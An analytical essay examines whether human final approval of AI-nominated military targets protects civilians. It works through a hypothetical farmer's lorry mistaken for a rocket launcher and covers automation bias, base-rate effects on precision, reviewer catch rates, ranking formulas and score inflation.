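# Human final authority over machine-nominated targets, and how far it protects civilians

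## From sensor data to a human decision to strike

Military targeting means choosing people and objects to attack and matching weapons to them. Armed forces long did this with maps, photographs and large staffs. Some now also use software that searches sensor data for possible targets, ranks them and passes them to a person, who decides whether to strike. The US military's Maven Smart System is one such tool, and reporters have described Israeli ones called Lavender and the Gospel. Governments present the final human decision as the safeguard against wrongful killing.

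At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 30 April 2026, Senator Jacky Rosen asked US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether there would always be a human in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). "We follow the law, and humans make decisions," he replied, and a little later, "AI is not making lethal decisions." President Trump had told Time magazine much the same earlier that month, according to Good Morning America.

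Hegseth was describing present practice. Rosen wanted the word "always", and Bloomberg's *Hegseth Calls Amodei a ‘Lunatic’ and Defends Pentagon Use of AI* noted that he did not respond to that directly. When the committee's chairman suggested that the answer was yes, Hegseth said the answer was that they follow the law. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon policy does not contain the human-in-the-loop requirement that officials and commentators often attribute to it.

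But suppose the claim is true without exception, and a person, not software, makes every decision to strike. Call this rule final authority. Whether it protects civilians is a separate matter, and depends heavily on what that person knows when they decide, which is late in the process.

### One lorry, from camera to crater

In a hypothetical case, a farmer is driving a flatbed lorry loaded with steel irrigation pipes along a road near a front line at dusk. From above, the stacked pipes look something like a rocket launcher.

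Military doctrines divide this process differently. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a six-phase cycle: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, assignment of forces, execution and a final assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses the cycle to four phases and warns that in practice these overlap and loop back. The steps below are more detailed than either version because they follow a single object.

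The lorry first appears in the data at the collection stage, when a drone's camera films the road. Quite possibly nobody is watching the feed, but people have already made important choices. A commander set the campaign's aims, a planner sent the drone to this road, and developers decided, perhaps years earlier, which types of target the software should look for.

Next, in detection, software draws a box round any patch of pixels that sufficiently resembles a vehicle. An analyst sees the box, but not the patches that fell below a threshold somebody set in advance. Classification, which often happens in the same instant, gives the box a label, such as "rocket launcher", and a score, such as 0.83. The labels come from a fixed list, so if "lorry carrying pipes" isn't on it, the software will give such a lorry whichever listed label fits best.

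Then the software, or an analyst using it, combines the sighting with other intelligence. Dorsey mentions satellite images, drone footage, intelligence reports and intercepted signals as the usual sources. For the lorry, suppose there is a phone call from the same stretch of road and a report from last week of rockets fired from nearby fields. The analyst now sees one entry backed by three pieces of evidence, which looks much stronger than a blurry box. But a person or a matching rule has already decided that the call and the report relate to this lorry, and that decision may be wrong. The call, for example, could have come from someone else who lives along the road.

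The lorry is now a nomination, meaning an object or person that software, or an analyst using it, puts forward as a possible target. The nomination is wrong, because a farmer's lorry full of pipes is not a lawful military target, but nobody in the chain knows that yet. People can be nominated too. Blanchard and Bruun describe lists that software generates by comparing a person's daily movements and habits with those of other suspected targets, who may themselves be only suspects.

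The system ranks the nominations by a score, such as likelihood of being hostile or military value. The lorry, nominated as a launcher, comes third because launchers are valuable. The officer who opens the list does not see the formula behind the ranking, and she may never reach the nominations lower down.

Review, the human check of a nomination before anyone approves a strike, begins only now. The officer sees a few seconds of video, the label, the score, a map and the two supporting items. She can replay the clip, and she might notice that the tubes are lying loose or that the lorry stopped at a farm. If she had seen the footage without the label, she might have identified the tubes as pipes straight away. Because the footage is already labelled, she has to find a reason to reject the label.

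If she passes the nomination, a legal adviser and a specialist in collateral damage take over. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants, as Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch puts it in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, and may not target the civilians.
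- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to keep harm to civilians to a minimum.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.

The collateral-damage specialist estimates how far a weapon's blast will reach and how many civilians are likely to be within that distance. The lorry is on an empty road at dusk, so the estimate is zero. It counts only civilians around the target, and it leaves out the driver because everyone now takes him for a member of a rocket crew. A check that exists to protect civilians therefore does not catch the mistake.

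The commander who approves the strike may see less information than anyone else involved. A summary might list one reviewed launcher, no expected civilian casualties, and available aircraft. The commander then approves an attack on a launcher, and nobody has raised the possibility that the target is a farmer.

During the strike, a pilot or drone operator may get a last look through a targeting camera and a chance to break off. There may be no such chance once a missile is on its way to fixed coordinates. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. They see a burnt flatbed and scattered tubes, which could equally be the remains of a launcher or a load of pipe. If the truck was carrying pipe and they write "launcher destroyed", the mistaken strike is recorded as a success.

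This example is deliberately unfavorable to the farmer. Real staffs differ in size, sources and care, and a good one might have spotted the pipes at several points. But after nomination, a staff can spot them only if someone questions the label.

### Advice, approval and supervision

The targeting software discussed here is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision but does not itself apply force. Blanchard and Bruun note that such systems can describe a situation (by filtering and flagging information), forecast what may happen next, or recommend an action, and that nominating a target is a form of recommendation. By contrast, the Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. This definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development,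 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun observe, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. According to Dorsey, people tend to regard errors in the software as non-critical because a human will check its output. This assumes that the check works, which is in doubt.

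A human *in* the loop must approve before the weapon is used, while a human *on* the loop watches and may intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous ones. If the person does nothing, because of distraction, say, or a dead radio link, a weapon with a human on the loop still hits the target, but one with a human in the loop does not.

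The same weapon can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends partly on policy, which commanders can change more quickly than engineers can modify a weapon.

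US rules also focus on the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that only compiles and ranks a list of targets seems to fall outside it, even if the list strongly influences who is killed.

### How a reviewer can go wrong

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer shows this bias if she sees a farmhand sitting on the tubes but dismisses this because the software has been right all week.

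Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when the officer approves the lorry as a target. An omission error is missing something because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the software also marks people on foot but misses two children walking home in a ditch near the road. The officer doesn't see them because, with nobody marked there, the officer doesn't search the ditch.

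A strike on the wrong target does not by itself prove that the officer trusted the software too much. If the video clip is poor and every item on the screen indicates a launcher, a careful officer with no special faith in software would also approve the strike. Warning officers against over-trust does little to help if they have no other evidence to look at.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a reliable automated recommendation. A week after the lorry, the same software finds a real launcher under some trees. An officer who has heard about the pipes refuses the nomination, and the launcher fires on a town that night. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't make a good reviewer, because civilians need someone who rejects the wrong nominations in particular.

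### What has to be true for approval to protect anyone

Final human authority works as a safeguard if the reviewer has information independent of the machine, has the time and standing to refuse a nomination, and in practice stops wrong nominations.

Information is independent if the software did not select, label or rank it. Replaying the drone clip barely qualifies, since the software chose it. A second pass by another aircraft at a lower angle would count, as would a call to someone who knows the road. An old report does not count if it came from the software's earlier guess about the same lorry.

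A congressional human rights commission opened a 2026 hearing on military AI with a story from Iraq, Military Times reported. In Kirkuk in 2004, US squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, shooting in celebration. Software analysing overhead footage could have correctly labelled the scene "armed men firing from a vehicle" without detecting the panic Ellison saw. This is one anecdote, and no army can put a sergeant next to every target, but an officer at a screen needs some other way to judge intent.

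It is hard to judge from outside whether the person deciding has enough time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that AI had compressed decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. This is her expert judgement, not a measurement. Standing concerns the consequences that person faces for refusing a target. If a junior officer has to justify every "no" to a colonel but never a "yes", an extra hour per target won't help much.

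Even a well-informed and unhurried reviewer can be wrong, so human review should also be judged by its catch rate, the share of wrong nominations it stops. This is easy to confuse with the rejection rate, the share of all nominations that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejects one nomination in ten can look conscientious and still miss most of the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 200 nominations are wrong and she rejects 20. If she picks them no better than chance, she will on average stop two of the wrong ones and let 18 through, while rejecting 18 real targets.

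Calculating a catch rate requires checking afterwards what the targets really were, including those that reviewers rejected. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another witness at the hearing, asked how far the Pentagon is even verifying the accuracy of the thousands of strikes it carries out.

An approval record can't fill that gap. Mysyshyn told the commission that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the commanders above them, not the software, must answer for whether an AI tool is used lawfully, and a signature is valuable because it identifies whom investigators should question. But the lorry's file would carry the same signature whether the officer had spent an hour with footage from a second drone or four seconds with the label, whether or not she could have refused, and whether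 her unit's reviews usually catch wrong nominations or never do.

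## Recognition errors and what a reviewer can catch

The software in the lorry example gave its label, "rocket launcher", a score of 0.83. The component that produces labels and scores is a recogniser. It takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. During training, developers run thousands of labelled pictures through it and adjust the multipliers until the output mostly matches the labels. For each patch of a new image, the last layer gives one raw number per label, and a common design converts these into shares that add up to one:

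score for a label = e^(its raw number) / sum of e^(raw number) over all labels

Suppose the list has three labels, and the lorry gets 3.0 for rocket launcher, 1.1 for military truck and 0 for tank. The scores are then 0.83, 0.12 and 0.04. The 0.83 is relative to the other two labels, which are also wrong, and doesn't mean there is an 83% chance of a launcher on the road. Real lists are longer but can also lack a civilian label. One dataset in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how recognisers fail, has 18 vehicle classes, all military, from the T-72 tank to "military truck".

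Developers can rescale a recogniser's confidence scores so that labels scored 0.83 are right about 83% of the time, but this holds only for images like the ones they checked. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example where this failed in 2021, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recogniser had been trained on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its scores implied 90%.

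Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the score at which a detection becomes a nomination. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software nominates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that it nominates. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the software nominates fewer farmers but misses more launchers. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) shows this trade-off in general-purpose, non-military detectors. A cautious detector drew one box round two neighbouring basketball courts, while a less cautious one separated them but produced 2.2 false alarms for every true detection.

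### Why rare targets mean many false alarms

Precision, the share of nominations that are correct, also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system scans:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a district has 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military, and that all the military vehicles and none of the others are lawful targets. A recogniser with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% nominates 900 of the military vehicles and 990 of the 99,000 civilian ones, so its precision is 900 out of 1,890, or 48%. More than half the vehicles on the list are civilian, although the recogniser misclassified only 1% of the civilian vehicles in the district.

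A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 99 wrong nominations and a precision of 90%. Achieving this would take a better recogniser, because raising the threshold alone would also lose real targets. If raising it cut sensitivity to 60%, the list would have 600 correct nominations and 99 wrong ones, and 400 military vehicles would be missed. A commander under fire from some of those 400 would probably want the threshold lowered again.

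Precision can also fall sharply when the software has not changed. The original recogniser would have a precision of 99% at a front line where half the vehicles are military, but 8% in a city where one vehicle in a thousand is.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show this problem. The recogniser in the district finds 900 military vehicles and correctly ignores 98,010 civilian ones, which makes it 98.9% accurate, slightly less than the 99% that a program would score if it never nominated anything.

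### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose an officer reviews all 1,890 nominations. The outcome depends on her catch rate and on how many valid targets she refuses.

| Catch rate | Valid targets refused | Wrong approvals | All approvals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | none | 990 | 1,890 | 52% |
| 30% | 5% | 693 | 1,548 | 45% |
| 80% | 10% | 198 | 1,008 | 20% |

The better reviewer provides substantial protection by preventing 792 wrongful approvals, but one in five approved targets is still civilian. The weaker reviewer rejects 342 nominations and hardly changes the share of errors.

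At 20 minutes each, 1,890 reviews take 630 hours, or about 79 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, the time sources have reported for some Israeli reviews in Gaza, they take 10.5 hours, which one person could finish in a long day. Twenty seconds is not long enough for a reviewer to ask for a second drone, though these figures don't measure how far the catch rate would fall.

Volume makes the reviewer's job harder still:

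wrongful approvals = nominations × (1 − precision) × (1 − catch rate)

If nominations rise tenfold and precision stays the same, the share of errors that reviewers miss must fall tenfold to keep the number of wrongful approvals constant. A reviewer who now catches 80% of errors would have to catch 98%, and one who catches 30% would have to catch 93%. With the same staff, reviewers would also have only two minutes per nomination instead of 20.

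A tenfold rise in targets is realistic. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system. Journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. CSIS maintains that the software speeds up decisions without a loss of rigour, but doesn't report what share of errors reviewers catch. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding.

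### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, directly measured how often people catch false matches made by face recognition software, which declares two photographs a match if their similarity passes a threshold. They collected pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy had wrongly matched, and sorted the pairs by how strict a threshold each would pass. The loosest group would pass only at settings that allow between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000. The strictest would pass at settings that allow between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Then 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs each, nine showing different people and three the same person.

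The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest group and 21% in the strictest. They also accepted only 67% of the true matches. (The paper's discussion claims that detection rates fell by more than half. On its own figures detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, and it was the misses that more than doubled.)

A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves false matches between people who look very alike, which reviewers miss more often. It is still safer overall. By rough arithmetic from these rates, a million comparisons of different people at the loosest setting would produce 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would miss about 90. At a setting of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, there would be ten, and reviewers would miss two. An army can't infer much about the catch rate at one threshold from the rate measured at another. The rate may also differ between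 products, since reviewers' miss rates differed almost twofold between algorithms. A buyer who compares recognisers only on accuracy could easily choose the one whose mistakes reviewers are most likely to miss.

The volunteers' task was in most respects easier than reviewing targets. People are unusually good at recognizing faces, the photographs were sharp and frontal, and there was no time limit. The volunteers also did not see the algorithm's answer, and Edakoth and colleagues expect that seeing it could lower the catch rate. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, though.

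The mix of cases also matters. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have inclined volunteers to answer "different". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this tendency to favour the more common answer the prevalence effect. In a targeting cell with a good recogniser, the more common answer is "yes, that's a launcher". If precision rises from 48% to 90% but the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, wrongful approvals drop from 198 to about 50, rather than to the 20 expected if the catch rate had stayed at 80%. A second reviewer may also help less than it seems, because both reviewers see the same mix of cases and come to favour the same answer.

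### Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the software

The nominations that the software gets wrong are not a random sample. Whatever misled the software may mislead the reviewer too.

Suppose half of the 990 wrong nominations come from poor images or old records that the reviewer also relies on, and that she catches only 10% of those but 80% of the rest. Although she is as careful as before, her overall catch rate is 45%, and she approves 545 civilian vehicles as targets instead of 198.

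A reviewer may miss the software's error if both rely on the same images or records. If the lorry's pipes appear as a grey smear at dusk, an officer replaying the clip will see the same smear. If the software nominates a building because a record wrongly lists it as a barracks, an officer who checks that record will find the same mistake. Before a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to CNN sources cited by Military Times. Adding more reviewers would not catch such an error if they all consulted the same outdated file.

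People tend to make different mistakes from machines. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), image classifiers agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, and adding a weak human to a team helped more than adding a stronger classifier. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured the overlap in errors on a quite different task, judging the safety of AI behaviour. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items, two AI models scored 0.60 and human–model pairs scored 0.41. A person is therefore a better second check than another model, but still far from an independent one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors also overlap in forecasting, and that instructing the model to reason differently from people did not reliably reduce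 the overlap. None of this work used drone footage, so the size of the overlap in targeting is unknown.

A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. Say the officer starts with even odds, and the footage alone makes a launcher three times as likely as not. The software, working from the same footage, also gives odds of three to one for a launcher. If she treats its output as separate evidence, she multiplies the two and gets nine to one, a probability of 90%. But there is only one piece of footage, so the right figure is still 75%. If she requires 85% before approving a strike, double counting would lead her to approve a strike on the lorry that she would otherwise have rejected.

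Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define overlap as the fraction of the machine's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. When overlap is low, advice helps even a person who double-counts. When overlap is moderate, weak software leaves the person worse off than no software, but the benefits of strong enough software can outweigh the harm. When overlap is high, the assisted person is never the best option, so either the person or the machine should decide alone. In their model, overlap stays roughly constant as the software improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. The model is theoretical, and real officers may discount advice as well as double-count it, but it suggests that an army gains more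 by giving reviewers a different source than by upgrading the recogniser they already share.

Some Air Force leaders limit AI to uses where the operator has something to compare its output with. Luke Cropsey, who led work on the service's battle network, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, people can still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should be. An officer can have that intuition about a familiar stretch of front, but not about a list of vehicles in a city she has never seen.

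### Maven's 60% and other field figures

In the best-known field figures, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in the present tense during the Iran war, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and are best treated as historical. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, makes a stronger claim. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the aims Maven has helped commands achieve, but doesn't give an accuracy figure, the test set or the weather conditions.

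The 60% figure appears to measure how often the software named an object correctly, without counting how many tractors it also called tanks, so it would not be precision even if it were current. If 60% is the software's sensitivity in the district of 100,000 vehicles, its precision would be 38% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 98% with a rate of 0.01%. The data therefore don't show that four strikes in ten hit the wrong thing, or that 84% accuracy would be safe.

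The categories a test uses also matter. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates detectors on military footage but merges tanks, army trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class. This was a sensible way to test models trained on civilian images. But a detector could get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank, even though the law of distinction is about that difference.

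A detector that works well in one place may work less well in another. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, lists road layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the changes that degrade vehicle detectors. The researchers recovered some of the lost performance by training on synthetic images of the new area. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, argues for faster adoption in *Sensing the Threat* (2026), but warns that models trained on a fixed dataset go out of date as opponents modify and disguise their equipment. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

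Missed tanks can endanger civilians as well as the attacker. An army that keeps missing camouflaged tanks has a reason to lower the threshold for nominating targets, and the extra nominations will include more civilian vehicles.

### Red crosses, aid convoys and unmarked lorries

Some civilian and medical objects carry a sign, such as the red cross or red crescent, that marks them as protected from attack. Software can find these signs. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector picking out the crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital.

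It is unclear whether targeting software recognises humanitarian actors in practice, because the Pentagon has no specific requirement that it do so, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article suggests that emblems are missing from the training data or treated as background noise, but it doesn't document this. It makes a stronger case that aid workers can resemble military units. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use radios heavily and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage, so software built on military patterns could easily mistake them for a military unit. The article also raises the possibility that software nominated two cars whose occupants had loaded water jugs, but says it is impossible to know how those targets were selected.

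Just Security proposes a pass/fail test, which software would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. It also proposes that commanders sign off that a system can handle the aid groups in their area. The test would need many trials, because software that misses one emblem in five could still get ten right in a row. To be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than one in a hundred, testers would need about 300 successes without a failure, in dust, in darkness and from the angles at which drones fly.

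An emblem must also be visible to the sensor. A thermal camera registers heat and may not show a painted cross, and a crew that launches a missile from far away does not see the emblem on the roof. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, therefore suggest that hospitals transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the source, check it against a database of protected sites, exchange a radio code with the building and break off the attack. If the database were out of reach, a person would decide. The scheme could still fail, because armies have struck medical sites whose coordinates they had been given. Hinck and colleagues cite Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015. For people on foot, they propose radio tags on every weapon, so that anybody without a tag counts as protected. This would require the cooperation of every arms manufacturer, army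 and militia, including militias with old rifles.

Most civilians have no emblem. The farmer's lorry has only pipes on its roof, so even perfect emblem recognition would not protect him.

### Would software misidentify fewer people than humans do?

Humans have a poor record of recognising targets, and any comparison with machines has to include it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski argue in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) that the debate has focused on keeping AI from being indiscriminate and has neglected how AI could protect civilians. A 2021 summary of the work by CNA, their research organisation, has the same title and sorts several thousand incidents into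 three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification, so that planners can see where a tool might help.

If a recogniser raises half as many false alarms as a tired analyst, over the same vehicles and with the same sensitivity, it will put half as many civilians on the target list. Pierson says that some models already outperform purely human workflows and that analysts still insist on validating by hand. Software can also look for reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a chosen radius around a target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the military's No Strike List, which can be out of date, and users can add phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid workers. A false alarm in this search causes a delay or a lost target, which is much less serious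 than killing a family. A reviewer also needs information that the recogniser lacks, and the added sources can provide it.

This is a good argument for building such tools, but not yet evidence that they work. The Afghan figure shows how often people got it wrong, and nobody has rerun those cases through a recogniser to see whether it would have done better. The Palantir account comes from the company's own engineers. The customer chooses the radius and the extra data, so a customer in a hurry can choose a small radius.

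Software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more wrongful strikes if it increases the number of targets. If analysts approve 100 targets and 20% are wrong, the army carries out 20 wrongful strikes. If software halves the error rate but the army now approves 500 targets, it carries out 50. If the army would have struck all 500 anyway, only more slowly, the software has prevented 50 wrongful strikes. If it could not have found the other 400 without the software, there are 30 more wrongful strikes than before. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could improve armies' records, but she told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed it offers is in tension with the time needed to find out who lives near a target.

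## How ranking decides what the reviewer sees

An officer with 1,000 nominations and one eight-hour shift will not get through them all, so the order of the list largely determines what she reviews. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's 2021 targeting doctrine, defines target analysis as working out a potential target's military importance, its priority for attack and the weapons required. Software can combine such considerations in a single score. A simple formula would multiply the likelihood that the label is right by a number for military value. On the evening the lorry appears, the top of the list might then look like this:

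| Nomination | Likelihood | Value (out of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | 0.90 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Command post in a block of flats | 0.70 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Rocket launcher (the lorry) | 0.83 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Ammunition store | 0.95 | 6 | 5.7 |

Suppose the officer has time for three reviews. She reaches the lorry and may approve it. If a planner had set the value of launchers at 5 instead of 8, the lorry would have scored about 4, even with the same footage. The officer, just as diligent, would have reviewed the ammunition store instead, and the farmer would have driven home.

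Multiplying likelihood by value also means that a valuable but doubtful target can rank above a more certain one. If the likelihoods are accurate, three in ten nominations like the command post are wrong, yet it ranks above an ammunition store that is almost certainly real. If the developer had required a likelihood of 90% before considering value, neither the command post nor the lorry would have been on the list.

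Urgency can change the order again. The lorry is moving and may be gone in ten minutes, so a developer might multiply its score by 1.3, which would raise the score to 8.6 and put the lorry at the top of the list. The officer then starts with the nomination she has least time to check. Under NATO doctrine, hitting time-sensitive targets may mean accepting a higher level of risk. A formula might also raise the scores of targets that an aircraft already overhead could hit, although the aircraft's position does not affect whether the target is lawful.

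In NATO doctrine, staff set priorities according to the commander's intent, objectives and guidance, and the commander approves the resulting list. When software ranks the targets, its developers make some of these choices, such as whether to multiply likelihood and value or add them. If a language model ranks the targets, as reporters say has happened in US operations, the commander may have no separate weights to inspect.

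The threshold for accepting a target may also vary with the target's value. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts said the accepted likelihood might be 95% for a low-value target and as low as 60% for a high-value one. His account is second-hand, but *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) also attributes the confidence levels used with Lavender to human commanders. If those likelihoods were accurate, one nomination in 20 would be wrong at 95% and eight in 20 at 60%.

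Choosing between such cut-offs is a targeting decision. The person who chooses 60% decides roughly how many wrong nominations will reach the reviewers, without picking out any particular victim. Other decisions of this kind come earlier. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines precautions across these stages. An officer who reviews one finished nomination comes in after most of that work, but her approval satisfies the rule of final authority whatever cut-off somebody else chose.

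### When commanders ask for more targets

Suppose that software sorts 1,000 nominations by likelihood alone, and that investigators later establish which ones were right:

| Score band | Nominations | Precision | Wrong nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| Bottom | 600 | 60% | 240 |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 69.5% | 305 |

The overall figure of 69.5% describes none of the three bands. An officer who spends her first month on the top band finds that the software is wrong one time in 20, and reasonably comes to trust it. When she moves to the bottom band, it is wrong eight times as often. If she goes on trusting it as before, she shows automation bias, even though neither she nor the software has changed.

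The officer moves further down the list when the commander asks for more targets. If he asks for 100, five of the nominations she reviews are wrong. If he asks for 400, 65 are wrong, and if he asks for all 1,000, 305 are wrong. Between 100 and 1,000 nominations, the list grows tenfold and the number of wrong nominations grows 61-fold. If she always caught 80% of the wrong nominations, she would approve one wrong target from the first 100 nominations but 61 from the full list. To approve only one from the full list, she would have to catch 304 of the 305.

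The catch rate would probably fall below 80% too, because she would have less time for each nomination and the remaining cases would be harder. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes inherent from induced shortages of time, and argues that induced shortages may trigger cognitive biases that weaken human control. An incoming missile creates an inherent shortage, because the crew has only seconds to respond whatever their commander wants. A commander who demands 1,000 targets by Friday induces a shortage, and could end it by asking for fewer.

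Before such software, an army could run out of targets. Tal Mimran, an Israeli international lawyer, told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that this usually happened within three or four weeks in conflicts with Hamas. A ranked list nearly always has a next entry, and lowering the cut-off is easier than sending more drones to look for better targets. Mimran also said that the quality of targets is rising. If quality were rising throughout the list, lowering the cut-off would be less dangerous.

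An army could estimate the precision of each band by investigating a random sample of its cases. A hundred cases from the bottom band would be enough to estimate its precision to within about ten percentage points. A sample from the top band, or one overall average, would not reveal a problem in the bottom band.

### Why the highest scores are too high

A score for military value is an estimate, so it can be written as:

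score = true value + error

Let zero stand for the average nomination, and suppose that true values and errors are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. One nomination scores 3. It could have a true value of 3 and no error, or a true value of 0 and an error of 3, or anything between or beyond these. Since values and errors vary equally, there is no reason to credit more of the score to one than to the other. The expected true value is therefore 1.5, half of what the screen shows. The general rule for bell curves is:

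expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The errors average zero over the whole list, so a tester who compared the average score with the average true value would find nothing wrong. But at the top of the list the errors are positive on average, because a large positive error is one way a nomination gets there.

Scanning more objects makes this worse. If ten farm buildings have no military value and each gets a score that is pure error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 such buildings, it will be about 3.2. The ten top-ranked buildings in a district can therefore have high scores even if the district contains no real targets.

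If all errors come from the same bell curve, the ranking is still useful, since a score of 3 has a higher expected true value than a score of 2. The order goes wrong when the software measures some objects more accurately than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. A vehicle filmed at dusk scores 3, with an error variance of 1, and a vehicle filmed at noon scores 2.5, with an error variance of 0.25. The rule gives expected values of 1.5 for the dusk vehicle and 2.0 for the noon vehicle, so the noon vehicle should rank higher, but the raw scores put the dusk vehicle first. Ranking by raw score therefore tends to move the least accurately measured objects, such as the lorry, up the list.

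Developers can correct for this by shrinking each score before ranking, as the rule does, if they know how large the errors are. They may know this for their test images but not for images from a new front, a new camera or a smoke-covered city.

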